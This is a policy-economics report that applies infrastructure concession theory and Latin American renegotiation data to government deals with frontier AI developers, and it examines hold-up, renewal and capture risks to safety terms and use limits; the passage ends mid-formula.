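# Renegotiation and capture risks in government partnerships with frontier AI developers

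## What deals do governments make with frontier AI developers, and what is a concession?

Frontier AI developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A government may buy the models for its own staff, test them for dangers before public release, or offer land and electricity for the data centres that run them. Many of these deals carry conditions. For example, the developer may agree to let officials examine a model before release, or the government may agree not to use it for certain purposes. The two sides settle these conditions at the start, when each can still walk away fairly easily, but leaving may be much harder a few years later.

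Governments have been in a similar position with the private companies that ran their water systems, roads, ports and power grids. Much of what economists know about public contracts that change after signing comes from one type of arrangement in those industries, the concession.

### How a concession works

A concession is a contract that gives a private firm the right to run a public service for a fixed period and collect its revenue, in return for meeting set obligations. Suppose a city has leaking water pipes and no money to repair them. It invites bids, picks the water company that offers the best terms, and signs a 30-year contract. The city still owns the pipes, pumps and land, but the company gets the exclusive right to use them and to bill households. The contract sets the tariff, with a formula for inflation and a review every five years. The company must pay to repair the leaks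 and connect a set number of new homes by year ten. If it fails, the city can fine it or, in serious cases, cancel the contract. After 30 years the whole system, including the new pipes, returns to the city, which can then invite bids again.

This outline follows *Granting and Renegotiating Infrastructure Concessions* (Guasch 2004), a World Bank study of more than 1,000 concessions that governments in Latin America and the Caribbean granted between 1985 and 2000. Guasch writes that concessions usually last 15 to 30 years, which tends to reflect the time investors need to recover their investment. Real contracts are often more complicated than the invented one. Argentina, for example, granted electricity concessions for 95 years, but auctions them again after the first 15 years and then every ten, and compensates an incumbent that loses.

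The company does not own the pipes, so it cannot sell or mortgage them. It has only the income from water bills, for as long as the city leaves the contract in place. The city has to monitor the company for three decades, checking repairs, approving tariff changes and settling disputes, even though the company knows far more about its own costs than any official does.

In an ordinary purchase, a city buys pumps and runs the water service itself. It may instead hire a firm to manage the service for a fee, but the city still pays for new pipes and bears the loss if customers' bills don't cover the costs. Under privatisation, the city sells the whole system, with no date for its return, and keeps only the powers of a regulator. Under a concession, the company takes on the investment and most of the commercial risk, while the state keeps ownership. By Guasch's count, 81 of the 91 Latin American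 and Caribbean water and sanitation projects that involved private firms between 1990 and 2000 were concessions.

### Four kinds of government AI deal

None of the AI deals described below is a concession in the strict sense. They give no developer an exclusive right to serve a country's citizens and charge them for it, and each developer keeps ownership of its model. The deals fall into four kinds, which commit the parties to very different degrees.

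The simplest deal is paid supply, in which a government buys the use of a model much as it buys other software. The US General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases on behalf of federal agencies, has an agreement with OpenAI that runs for 27 months from 1 October 2026. GSA says agencies pay half the usual price for what they use, with no platform fee and no minimum order. Each agency places and funds its own order, according to OpenAI's *A new offer for US government organizations*. So an order binds both sides, but agencies are not obliged to place one. GSA announced the price and length and said the agreement includes its own AI terms and conditions, but did not print them in the announcement.

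State governments buy in the same way. In July 2026, Anthropic agreed to sell its model Claude to government agencies in California at half price (California Department of Technology, *California expands AI access across state government through Anthropic partnership*, 2026). OpenAI announced nearly identical terms for state and local agencies there on 4 December 2026 (Constantin, *OpenAI follows Anthropic with a discounted ChatGPT deal for California*, 2026). Anthropic's sale goes through a shared purchasing programme, and California posts the programme's vendor contracts on its procurement websites (California Department of Technology, *New Statewide Integrated Technology IT Shared Services (SITeS) Contract Process*). A government can therefore publish the text of a paid deal if it chooses to. The one-dollar offers of 2025, through which GSA obtained up to a year of Claude for each participating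 agency, also count as paid supply.

In a voluntary testing agreement, a developer lets government specialists examine its models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the US Commerce Department, announced such agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the evaluators see models before release and can continue testing them afterwards. Developers frequently provide versions with safeguards weakened or removed so that evaluators can find out the worst a model can do. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by the time of the announcement. The announcement did not include the text of the agreements or mention payment or an end date. It described any resulting changes to developers' products as voluntary.

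The voluntary testing framework that the White House completed in August 2026 is even more secret. Only the participating companies would see it, according to three people familiar with the plans cited in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The White House had not published it as of 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Without the terms of such an arrangement, outsiders cannot check whether a company has kept its side.

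A memorandum of understanding is a signed statement of what two parties intend to do. Australia and Anthropic signed one on 1 April 2026, and the Australian Government (2026) has published it in full. Anthropic intends to exchange technical findings with Australia's AI Safety Institute, and undertakes to align its Australian operations with the government's expectations for data centres. The memorandum involves no payment and has no end date. It is "not intended to have legal effect", gives Anthropic no preference in government purchasing, and leaves Australia free to deal with Anthropic's competitors. Of the deals described here, it has the most accessible text and commits the parties to the least. Britain has signed similar memoranda. Memoranda and testing agreements overlap somewhat. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* records that the first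 US testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, were also memoranda.

In the fourth kind, data-centre and national access deals, a government helps a company build computing capacity on its territory, or secures access to models or computing power for its researchers, businesses or population. AAP's *AI giant Anthropic signs safety pact with Australia* reports that in June 2025 the Australian government unveiled a $20 billion deal with Amazon Web Services to fund data-centre infrastructure. The example is imperfect because Amazon Web Services mainly rents out computers and does not count here as a frontier developer. The Anthropic memorandum suggests what a similar deal with a developer might contain. The parties discuss forecasting infrastructure needs, expanding Australia's energy supply, and giving local industry and researchers access to Anthropic's infrastructure, but only as intentions.

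In these deals, the company typically puts up much of the capital, while the state contributes permits, land or grid connections. The contracts behind the announcement, which cover land, power and capacity, determine how firmly the deal binds and for how long, but companies often treat them as confidential. A data centre lasts for many years and can't be moved, so this kind of deal is the closest to that of the water company, with its pipes in the ground.

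### Conditions from the state, limits from the developer

These deals contain two kinds of safety terms, which public debate often confuses. State-set conditions are duties a government places on a developer, such as testing before release, disclosure and incident reporting. Use limits are restrictions a developer places on what a customer, including a government, may do with its model.

The standard clause that GSA drafted for federal AI contracts in early 2026 is a good example of conditions set by the state. It covered disclosure, security, data rights and performance standards, according to Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI procurement rules would introduce new disclosure and use rights requirements* (2026). A testing agreement with CAISI also sets such conditions, since the developer does what the government asks, even if the government can enforce little when the agreement is voluntary.

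Some safety rules that surround a deal bind government officials and place no duty on developers such as OpenAI or Anthropic. For example, California requires its executive departments to complete a risk assessment before they buy an AI tool through the shared programme, and to consult the Department of Technology if the intended use is high-risk.

Limits on how a government may use an AI product usually come from the vendor's own terms. In Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?*, Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, explains that US agencies most often buy AI as a commercial product on commercial terms, so negotiations start from the vendor's acceptable-use policy. Officials can ask for broader rights, but the vendor has to agree and often wants something in return. An agency that orders through a General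 Services Administration (GSA) master agreement inherits the terms GSA negotiated and can change little. Other routes leave nearly all the terms to negotiation, including the one the Pentagon used in 2025 for AI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

The opposite standard is "any lawful use", which lets the government use a model for any legal purpose, whatever the developer's own policies say. Suppose a developer forbids the use of its model for mass surveillance, but the law permits some form of it. An agency that used the model for that form of surveillance would breach a contract that included the developer's limit, but not one that allowed any lawful use.

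A single clause can contain both kinds of term. GSA's first draft would have imposed disclosure duties on contractors and given the government a licence to use their systems "for any lawful Government purpose". According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), GSA pulled back from that licence in the version it released for comment in June. A government can therefore tighten its own conditions and try to remove the developer's limits in the same document, so a claim that "safety terms" have become stronger or weaker is unclear unless it specifies whose terms it means.

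### Renegotiation, renewal and capture

Renegotiation is a significant change to a signed contract that the contract's own adjustment clauses did not provide for. If the water company announces in year three that it cannot connect the new homes by year ten, and the city agrees to year fifteen, they have renegotiated. Raising the tariff by the inflation formula or adjusting it at the five-yearly review does not count, because the contract provides for both. Guasch draws the same distinction, and does not regard every renegotiation as a failure, since no contract foresees everything and some changes leave both the company and the public better off. Guasch objects to opportunistic renegotiation, which a party seeks because the other side has become dependent, not because circumstances changed unforeseeably.

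A renewal is a new agreement made after the old one expires. OpenAI's federal offer expires at the end of 2028, so if OpenAI and GSA agreed on a higher price from 2029, that would be a renewal. They would be renegotiating if, halfway through the term, OpenAI persuaded GSA to accept a smaller discount or GSA persuaded OpenAI to drop a use limit.

The distinction between renegotiation and renewal matters because contract lengths differ so much. A water company with a 30-year contract has to reopen it if it wants better terms before the contract ends. An AI supplier's contract comes up for renewal in a little over two years, by which time an agency's staff may have built their daily work around the product. Either party can therefore get new terms by waiting. A count of renegotiations alone would leave out terms changed at renewal. It would also leave out memoranda without legal effect, since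 a party to one can stop cooperating without renegotiating.

Capture occurs when a public body's decisions are steered towards the interests of the firms it oversees or buys from, and away from the public's. This can happen without any change to the contract. For example, an inspector who has come to share a water company's outlook may accept its figures on leaks too readily, so its duty to make repairs isn't enforced. Similarly, a testing office that relies on AI developers' goodwill for early access to their models might soften an unwelcome finding to keep that access. CAISI both evaluates the companies' models and serves as the industry's main point of contact in the US government. Holding both roles creates a risk of capture, but isn't evidence that it has happened.

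### The question

Once a government and a frontier AI developer depend on each other, do the government's conditions and the use limits they agreed to at the start remain in force, and does anyone still enforce them?

Guasch warns of opportunism on both sides of a concession. After the company has made investments it can't recover, the government may be tempted to take the value for itself, for instance by holding tariffs down. The company can also insist on a better contract once it is running the service. Both risks could plausibly arise in AI. An agency that has reorganised its work around one model may accept less disclosure rather than lose the model. A developer that needs government contracts, building permits and electricity may give up a use limit it once called essential.

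Between a developer and an ordinary customer, whichever side depends more on the other will generally concede more. A government also makes the law, so the more it needs a model, the more reason it has to use powers that other customers lack. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a mid-2026 commentary in the Cairo Review, predicts that if frontier models become central to military operations, the state will demand assured access and the right to override the developer. This is a forecast, and military use is the case where it is most likely to hold. Still, a state's dependence on a developer could weaken the conditions the state sets, the limits the developer sets, or both.

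## Why can signed terms be reopened once one side depends on the other?

If a water company stops repairing pipes, or an AI developer stops reporting incidents, the government can in principle sue under its contract. But a judge can enforce only what the contract covers and what someone can prove, and a government that needs the service every day may be unable to wait for a ruling. Much of the economics of this problem grew out of an argument about utilities. In 1968 the economist Harold Demsetz proposed that governments auction the right to run a monopoly. According to Crocker and Masten (1996), his proposal prompted Oliver Williamson and Victor Goldberg to work out in detail what markets and regulation could each achieve.

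### What a contract leaves out

Economists call a contract incomplete if it cannot specify what happens in every future situation. *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson's Nobel lecture (2009), argues that all complex contracts are incomplete because people can foresee and think through only so much. Most gaps do little harm. The parties treat the contract as a rough framework, fill the gaps as they go, and keep the courts as a last resort. Gaps become serious when something unexpected happens, the stakes are high, and the parties depend on each other.

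*Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (Hart and Moore, 1985) models a buyer and a seller who sign a contract now for delivery later. By the delivery date, both will know what the good is worth to the buyer and what it costs the seller. Those amounts depend on exchange rates, strikes, the threat of war and much else, which the parties can't fully describe in advance. They may not even know how such events would affect them until they have worked together for a while. A court never learns the value or the cost, only whether delivery took place, what the buyer paid, and what is in any letters the parties produce. The contract can therefore set a price but can't tie it directly to the seller's true costs.

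A duty to report "significant" safety incidents has a similar gap. The agency and the developer may both know that a failure was significant, yet neither may be able to prove it to a judge.

Tirole (1999), in *Incomplete Contracts*, points to a tension between two usual assumptions of incomplete contract theory, that the parties are rational and that transaction costs (here, the costs of writing and enforcing terms) prevent them from writing a complete contract. Parties who can work out what they stand to gain or lose might also find a way around the missing clauses. The theory arguably explains the effects of a gap in a contract better than its causes.

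### From many bidders to one partner

Only one company can sensibly run a city's water pipes, but several can compete for the contract. A World Bank note on franchising credits this idea to Edwin Chadwick, who called it competition "for the field", as distinct from competition "within the field". Competition for the field puts pressure on bidders until one of them signs.

After signing a contract, the parties start to invest in the relationship. Williamson calls an asset specific if moving it to another use or customer would reduce its value. Pipes are specific as soon as they are laid, while other assets, such as the skills employees learn on the job, become specific gradually. Once the parties have made such investments, a contest among many bidders becomes a relationship between very few. Williamson notes that this holds both during the contract and at renewal. Oliver Hart gives an example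 in a UBS profile of Williamson. A coal mine can't move, but any of the country's power companies could build a plant next to it. Once one of them has, the mine and the plant have to deal with each other.

Either side can then attempt a hold-up, using the dependence the other developed after signing to extract better terms. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) illustrates this with a printing press. Buying the press costs its owner the equivalent of $4,000 a day over its life, and running it costs another $1,500 a day. A publisher agrees to pay $5,500 a day, so the owner just breaks even. A second publisher would pay at most $3,500 a day, and moving the press elsewhere would bring in the equivalent of $1,000 a day.

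Once the owner has installed the press, the first publisher can claim financial trouble and cut its payment to just above $3,500. The owner loses almost $2,000 a day but has no better offer. Without the second publisher, the owner could lose up to $3,000 a day before moving the press made sense.

The press owner can also hold up the publisher. A newspaper that can't quickly find another press will lose heavily if it misses even a few issues, so the owner might report breakdowns or unusual maintenance costs and ask for more money. Removing the press would be illegal, and a court might forbid it, but Klein and colleagues argue that the threat is still credible because even a short delay would be so expensive. Enforceable contracts therefore don't fully solve the problem. Klein and colleagues suggest that this risk is why newspapers generally owned their presses, while book publishers, who were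 in less of a hurry and could use a press anywhere in the country, generally did not.

Even if several frontier AI developers compete hard for a government contract, the winner may have considerable power over the agency two years later. Apart from the courts, the main check on this power that Klein and colleagues describe is the loss of future business. A developer that exploits one agency may lose orders from others.

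### When the firm has more to lose

Raymond Vernon's *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971) described how bargaining power shifts from multinational companies to the countries where they invest, an idea that became known as the obsolescing bargain. Eden and Molot explain that the company has more bargaining power at first because it can invest in many places, so the host government offers it incentives to come. Once the company has built its mine or factory, the government can hold those assets hostage, and the original bargain becomes obsolete.

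*Concessions of Infrastructure in Latin America* (Guasch, Laffont and Straub, 2005) describes several governments that went back on terms signed with concession holders. In Limeira, Brazil, the mayor refused water tariff increases that the contract made automatic, arguing that a previous administration had signed an unfair deal. The regional government of Pernambuco cut road tolls shortly before an election. In Tucumán, Argentina, a new local government took office in 1995 and tried to limit agreed increases in water tariffs, and the company abandoned the concession the following year. After the 2001 crisis, Argentina's national government converted tariffs into devalued pesos, although the contracts tied them to the dollar.

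A state that reopens signed terms also harms itself, because investors who expect this may stay away or ask for a higher return. Guasch and colleagues report estimates that the risk adds between 2 and 6 percentage points to the cost of capital, depending on the country and sector. In Buenos Aires, the regulator let the water company raise tariffs by 3.5% for each point added to its cost of capital. Thomas and Worrall, in *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation*, argue that a host country may gain in the short term by seizing an investment but has a long-term reason to stay on good terms with investors. A government that expects to lose office soon probably gives that reason less weight.

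An AI developer that has paid for a data centre is exposed in the same way. The government could press it for lower prices, more disclosure or looser use limits.

### A worked example

Suppose a government agency buys an AI model on the condition that the provider discloses the results of its safety tests. The condition is worth 20 to the agency, in some unit of money. The next-best provider would accept the same condition, but its model is worth 10 less to the agency. Soon after signing, the provider asks the agency to drop the condition. Agreeing would cost the agency 20 and switching providers would cost it only 10, so the agency would rather switch, and the provider has little reason to insist.

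Two years later, the agency has built its software around the model and trained its staff to use it, so switching would cost 40. The other provider's model is still worth 10 less, so leaving would cost 50 in total. If the current provider now threatens to withdraw unless the agency drops the disclosure condition, the agency loses 20 by agreeing and 50 by refusing. It agrees, even though it values disclosure as much as before and the rival model is just as good as it was.

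The agency gives way only if it believes the provider's threat to leave. Suppose the provider's revenue from the agency exceeds its other costs by 30, and complying with the condition costs it 15. The provider makes 15 if it stays and complies but nothing if it leaves, so the agency can refuse and the provider will keep supplying the model. Hart and Moore make this point with a buyer who writes to the seller, threatening not to buy unless the price is cut sharply. The seller can ignore the letter and deliver as agreed, because the buyer is still better off accepting the goods. The provider's threat would be credible if its revenue from the agency exceeded its other costs by only 12, because it would then lose 3 by staying and complying.

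In Hart and Moore's model, both parties know each other's values and costs. A real agency may have little idea what compliance costs the provider, so the provider could exaggerate. *Competition for the Market*, a page from the Regulation Body of Knowledge, notes that operators use their better information in this way to press regulators for renegotiation. A provider with many government customers might even carry out a threat to leave at a loss, to discourage the others from insisting on the same condition. But it would lose more by leaving if it had to pay damages or if other agencies stopped trusting it.

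So far, the agency could only accept or refuse. Suppose instead that the threat is credible and the provider lets the agency choose between dropping the condition and paying to keep it. Compliance costs the provider 15 and the condition is worth 20 to the agency, so both would prefer any payment between those amounts to dropping the condition. The agency may be able to pay less. In Hart and Moore's basic model, the party that would be happy to continue under the old contract can dictate the new terms, and it offers just enough to stop the other from leaving, which here would be 3. The agency keeps the condition in either case, but it may have to pay extra for something the provider had already promised.

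### Conditions that mostly benefit outsiders

The result is different if most of the benefit goes to people outside the contract. Suppose disclosure is still worth 20 in total, but the agency's own share is only 5. The remaining 15 goes to researchers, other agencies and the public, who learn from the test results. If the agency accepts a discount of 10 to drop the condition, the provider saves 15 in compliance costs and comes out 5 ahead. The agency loses 5 in benefits but receives the discount of 10, so it also gains 5. Outsiders lose 15. The provider doesn't need to threaten the agency, and this could happen even if the agency could switch providers for free.

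Williamson recounts Ronald Coase's argument that if people could bargain at no cost, they would reach an efficient result regardless of who held which rights at the start. In this example, the outsiders would pool their money to pay the agency to keep the condition. In practice, there are too many of them to do this, and they may not know that the agency and the provider are talking.

Once an agency depends on a provider, its price terms are better protected than its terms on testing and disclosure. If the provider raises its price, the agency pays the full increase from its own budget, so it has every reason to object. A court can also check what the agency paid. A court would find it much harder to establish whether the provider tested a model adequately or disclosed a problem promptly, and Klein and colleagues point out that for some assets it may be essentially impossible to specify every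 aspect of quality in a contract. A provider could therefore test less thoroughly without asking anyone to change the contract.

Some safety terms are less vulnerable to renegotiation. An agency will defend a condition more firmly if it would suffer most of the harm from dropping it, for instance because its own staff would act on the model's mistakes. It also can't bargain away a legal requirement it has no power to waive.

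Limits set by the developer are vulnerable in the same way. A ban on mass surveillance, for example, mostly benefits the people officials would otherwise watch. A developer that values the limit at 5 might give it up for government business worth 15, and the people affected would have no part in the negotiation.

### Bidding below cost

A firm that expects to reopen a contract can bid less for it. Suppose a road costs 100 to build and maintain, and every bidder expects to make an extra 20 by renegotiating later. Competition will push the winning bid down to 80. The city seems to have saved 20, but it pays that 20 when the contract is renegotiated.

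Engel, Fischer and Galetovic (2014) derive this result in *Renegotiation in Public-Private Partnerships*, assuming identical firms and perfect competition. With few bidders, the winning bid may be higher than the firm's costs. If firms differ, renegotiation can also distort the choice of winner. A firm that could build the road for 90 but expected to gain nothing from renegotiation would lose to the bidder at 80, which has higher building costs but is better at negotiating.

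A low bid doesn't prove that the bidder planned to renegotiate. The usual explanation is the winner's curse, in which the bidder with the most optimistic forecast wins and then discovers that the forecast was wrong. But Engel and colleagues cite studies by Laure Athias and Antonio Nuñez in which firms underbid more where institutions were weaker and renegotiation was easier, which fits deliberate underbidding. The one-dollar AI offers that US agencies received in 2025 are also ambiguous. A developer might charge so little because it expects agencies to become dependent, but software companies also discount heavily just to get customers to try a product.

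### Renegotiation without hold-up

Hold-up requires one side to exploit the other, but governments sometimes want to renegotiate as much as the firm does. Engel and colleagues model this in public-private partnerships, which include concessions.

The model has two periods with an election between them. The government has 1 unit of money for infrastructure and spends I₁ before the election and I₂ after it. Public welfare is u(I₁) + u(I₂). Each additional bit of spending in a period adds less welfare than the one before, so the best plan is to spend half in each period. The legislature therefore caps spending before the election at ½. The government, however, cares about the second period only if it is still in office, so it wants to maximise u(I₁) + p(I₁)u(I₂), where p is its chance of re-election, which rises with spending before the vote. It would like to spend more than ½ early, both because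 it may lose office and because the spending wins votes. For instance, if u is the square root of spending and p is fixed at one half, the government would prefer to spend 0.8 before the election.

Under ordinary procurement, the government pays for works out of its current budget, so the cap prevents this. With a concession, the government can ask the firm to finance additional works worth 0.3 now and promise higher tolls or a longer contract in return. This is in effect a loan to the government outside the budget. Government accounts often don't record the promise as debt, so the legislature doesn't vote on it.

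In the example above, the government gets the works it wanted and commits 0.8 in total, whichever side is better at bargaining. If the government has all the bargaining power, it repays the firm exactly 0.3 for the additional works. If the firm has all of it, it can charge more for those works, but it will have had to bid lower to win the contract. It would bid about 0.32 for works that cost 0.5, and later receive about 0.48 for the additional works, which cost 0.3. In both cases, later governments or the people who use the road pay the bill.

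Engel and colleagues give two examples from Chile. After floods in Santiago in 2001, the government wanted new storm drains but was unwilling to pay for them from the budget or borrow the money. It renegotiated three urban highway concessions so that the companies would build the drains, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars, with the first payments due several years later. The second example is an 8-kilometre bypass to the port of San Antonio, valued at about $45 million, which the president had promised as a candidate would be toll-free. The government added the bypass to an existing highway concession and let the company raise tolls there instead.

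The model simplifies heavily. For example, it assumes that the legislature wants only to maximise public welfare, which Engel and colleagues themselves call "a big assumption". It also implies that a government certain of re-election has no reason to renegotiate in this way. Still, *Soft Budgets and Renegotiations in Public-Private Partnerships* (Engel, Fischer and Galetovic, 2009) finds that Chilean data are consistent with the model's predictions. It also shows that the incentive to renegotiate disappears if the government has to count the firm's investment as its own current spending.

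Budgets don't record the value of a disclosure duty or a testing requirement. An AI agency that couldn't afford a price rise, or wanted more computing capacity than its budget allowed, could offer to relax one of these conditions instead of paying the provider more, and the legislature would see no increase in spending.

### When renegotiation helps

Guasch accepts in a World Bank study that some contract changes are worth making. Suppose a buyer values a good at 100 and has agreed to pay 70, but the seller's costs rise unexpectedly from 60 to 80. The seller would rather not deliver at 70. Raising the price to between 80 and 100 saves a trade that benefits both parties. This is the main reason for renegotiating in Hart and Moore's model. Engel and colleagues add that the parties should make such changes transparently. An AI contract might require a test that newer models have made meaningless,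 and a better one could help the agency, the provider and the public.

Guasch and colleagues distinguish "Pareto improving" renegotiation, which makes at least one party better off and neither worse off, from "rent shifting", which moves profit from one party to the other. Whether a change to safety terms is Pareto improving depends on who counts as a party. When the agency dropped a disclosure condition for a discount of 10, both signatories gained at everyone else's expense.

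The signatories can't easily rule out bad changes in advance, because they can always tear up the contract if both want to. In *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, the published version of their paper, Moore and Hart (1988) conclude that this severely limits how far the first contract can control later revisions. The working paper shows that if either party can deny having received the other's proposals, the contract can do little more than fix one price for delivery and another for non-delivery. With a reliable public record of every message, the contract can require each party to respond and penalise silence, which gives the parties much more control over how the terms may change.

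## How often were infrastructure concessions renegotiated, and who gained?

Guasch tabulated 942 infrastructure contracts that governments in 17 Latin American and Caribbean countries signed with private firms between the mid-1980s and 2000. Mexico, Brazil, Chile, Peru and Argentina account for 789 of them. A renegotiation could change tariffs, investment plans, exclusive rights, guarantees, fees, coverage targets, service standards or contract length. Guasch counts each renegotiated contract once, no matter how many times the parties reopened it.

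### How often, and how soon

The parties renegotiated 281 of the 942 contracts, or 30%. The rate was 74.4% in water and sanitation, 54.7% in transport, 9.7% in electricity and about 1% in telecommunications. Nearly all the telecoms deals were outright privatisations or sales of radio spectrum, so Guasch often leaves them out, which raises the overall rate to 41.5%.

Guasch attributes the low renegotiation rates in electricity and telecoms partly to competition. If an electricity company threatens to leave, the government can often turn to another supplier, but a city rarely has a second water company. This fits the theory of hold-up. However, the industries also differed in other ways. Governments negotiated most energy contracts directly with one company, for example, while they auctioned most of those in transport and water.

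Renegotiation came early. In his book, Guasch reports that it happened an average of 2.2 years after the award (1.6 years in water and 3.1 in transport), in contracts that usually ran for 15 to 30 years. Of the renegotiated contracts, 85% changed within four years. These averages are rough. For 307 transport and water contracts from the same data, Guasch and colleagues give an average of 3.5 years, longer than either sector average in the book.

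The data probably make renegotiation look rarer and quicker than it was. Guasch gives a year of award for 896 contracts, and governments awarded 524 of them in 1997 or later. The data stop in 2000 or 2001, so they cover no more than about the first four years of most contracts and miss any later renegotiation. Guasch accepts that the renegotiation rate is likely an underestimate. After the data ended, Argentina's economic crisis led to the renegotiation of practically all its infrastructure concessions.

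### Who asked, and who gained

Operators made 61% of the requests to renegotiate, governments 26%, and the two together 13%. The split depended heavily on who bore the risk. Operators made 83% of the requests under price caps, where the regulator sets a maximum price and the operator bears any rise in costs. They made only 26%, and governments 34%, under rate-of-return regulation, where prices follow costs so that the operator earns an agreed return.

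Guasch's figures on who requested renegotiation are hard to reconcile. The main tables attribute 66% of requests in the water sector to operators, but an appendix table covering 89 water concessions lists only 4 renegotiations initiated by firms and 59 by governments. Because the main tables count requests and the appendix counts contracts, a few operators who asked repeatedly might explain part of this very large difference. In the five-country sample of transport and water contracts, governments initiated 94 of the 162 renegotiations, firms 53, and both parties 15. The evidence that operators usually started the process is therefore much weaker than the evidence that renegotiation was common.

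Guasch's figures on the results of renegotiation are more one-sided. The table shows the share of renegotiated contracts in which each term changed in a given direction. One renegotiation could change several terms.

| Term | In the operator's favour | Against the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Deadlines for investment | 69% (later) | 18% (earlier) |
| Tariffs | 62% (higher) | 19% (lower) |
| Asset value used to calculate the operator's return | 46% | 22% |
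| Annual fee to the government | 31% (lower) | 17% (higher) |

62% of renegotiations reduced the amount the operator had to invest, 59% let it pass more types of cost straight on to customers, and 38% extended the contract. Guasch concludes that renegotiation hurt users on average.

A renegotiation in the operator's favour improves on the signed contract but doesn't necessarily make the operator profitable. Guasch cites preliminary estimates by Vivien Foster and colleagues of what investors earned in the region during the 1990s. Water investors earned 13.0% a year, less than the roughly 15.5% their risk called for. Energy investors earned 14%, about what they needed, and telecoms investors earned 26.8% against a required 14%. Returns were therefore lowest in water, where renegotiation was most common, and highest in telecoms, where it was rare. Results varied a lot between firms, but the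 averages don't suggest that water companies generally got rich by reopening their contracts. Many may have bid too low and recovered only part of the difference. Governments also refused some of the tariff increases they had agreed to.

Users could lose even when the operator's profits were modest. Guasch cites an estimate that Argentina's water companies became about 6% more efficient each year. Tariffs at the country's largest water concession still rose by 1.75% a year after inflation. Guasch argues that customers across the region seldom benefited much from such improvements, and that governments kept some of the gains through taxes.

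### What went with renegotiation

Guasch compares renegotiation rates between contracts with different features. The first column of figures below covers the whole data set, and the others cover transport and water alone.

| Feature of the contract | All sectors | Transport | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator in place | 17% | 31% | 41% |
| No regulator in place | 61% | 63% | 88% |
| Rules set in a law | 17% | 56% | 56% |
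| Rules set in a decree | 28% | not given | 83% |
| Rules set in the contract | 40% | 71% | 70% |
| Duties set as investments | 70% | 76% | 85% |
| Duties set as results | 18% | 19% | 25% |
| Price cap | 42% | 59% | 89% |
| Rate-of-return regulation | 13% | 35% | 14% |
| Award to the lowest tariff | 60% | 60% | 82% |
| Award to the highest fee | 11% | 33% | 67% |

These raw comparisons do not control for other factors, so a feature may be associated with renegotiation only because it was common in water contracts. The sector columns help with this, although some groups are small. For example, only 12 of the 89 water concessions in the appendix had a regulator.

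The gap in renegotiation rates between contracts that require investments and contracts that require results is nearly the same within a sector as across all sectors. A contract of the first type might require a water company to spend $50 million on pipes, while one of the second type might require it to connect 10,000 homes, which is easier to check. Guasch argues that spending duties cause constant disputes because someone has to decide what counts as investment and what it was worth. Firms often argued that redundancy payments should count, and some bought equipment from their own subsidiaries at inflated prices.

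How the winner was chosen matters less than the first column suggests. Contracts awarded for the lowest tariff had a renegotiation rate 49 percentage points higher than those awarded for the highest fee to the government, but the gap falls to about 27 points in transport and 15 in water. Guasch plausibly argues that the gap exists because a company that has paid a large upfront fee loses it by walking away, whereas one that only promised low tariffs has paid nothing. Tariffs are also reviewed every few years, which gives the operator regular chances to ask for more.

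In both sectors, concessions were renegotiated less often where there was a regulator, and also where a law set the rules. But water concessions were renegotiated more often where a decree set the rules than where the contract did, so renegotiation rates do not always rise from law to decree to contract.

Outside telecoms, the parties renegotiated 46% of the contracts that governments awarded by competitive bidding but only 8% of those they negotiated directly with a single company. Guasch's explanation is that a company negotiating alone with a government can get generous terms at the start, so it has little reason to ask for better ones later. With no rivals to undercut, it also has no reason to make an offer it can't afford. When the parties did renegotiate these deals, it was usually because a new government objected to what its predecessor had given away, or because the same government's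 priorities had changed.

On this reading, a low rate of renegotiation can be a sign of a bad contract. Guasch recommends competitive bidding despite these figures, and cites an estimate that it cuts costs by more than 20% compared with direct awards.

The industries involved probably explain much of the gap as well. Outside telecoms, 143 of the 184 directly negotiated contracts were in energy, where renegotiation was rare anyway. If the method of award had made no difference within any sector, applying each sector's overall rate to the mix of contracts would still give renegotiation rates of roughly 20% for direct awards and 51% for auctions. This gap is most of the difference Guasch found.

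### What the regressions add

Regressions estimate how much each feature matters when the others stay the same. Guasch ran them on between 372 and 423 contracts, depending on the version. A marginal effect here is the number of percentage points by which a feature changes the probability of renegotiation. Guasch's summary gives these ranges:

- Having a regulator lowered the probability by 20 to 40 points.
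- Awarding the contract to the highest fee, and not to the lowest tariff, lowered it by 20 to 30 points.
- A price cap raised it by 20 to 30 points compared with rate-of-return regulation.
- Investment duties and competitive bidding each raised it by 10 to 20 points.
- Devaluations raised it by 10 to 15 points, and elections by 3 to 5.

Competition is therefore still associated with renegotiation, but much less strongly than the raw gap of 38 points suggests. The exact sizes of these effects are somewhat uncertain. In Guasch's appendix, the effect of a regulator is about 50 points, which is outside the range given in the summary. In one version, about 91% of the 372 contracts had a regulator, so the estimate depends on the roughly 35 that didn't. The main regressions also omit sector, though Guasch's separate regressions for water and transport gave broadly similar results, except that the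 award criterion mattered less.

Guasch points out a deeper problem, endogeneity. Governments and firms choose contract clauses partly because of what they expect to happen. For instance, a government that expects a road to attract little traffic may guarantee the operator a minimum income. If the parties later renegotiate, the guarantee will look like a cause of the renegotiation, even if weak traffic was the reason for both.

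Guasch, Jean-Jacques Laffont and Stéphane Straub tried to deal with this in two studies of the same 307 transport and water contracts in Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Mexico. *Renegotiation of Concession Contracts in Latin America* (working paper 2002, journal version 2008) covers renegotiations that firms asked for. The second study covers those that governments asked for.

In the firm-led model, an operator signs before it knows whether its costs will be high or low. If they turn out to be high, it would lose money under the contract and wants to reopen it. The government spends money on enforcing the contract, which works only some of the time. The probability of renegotiation is

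(1 − ν − ε) × (1 − θπ),

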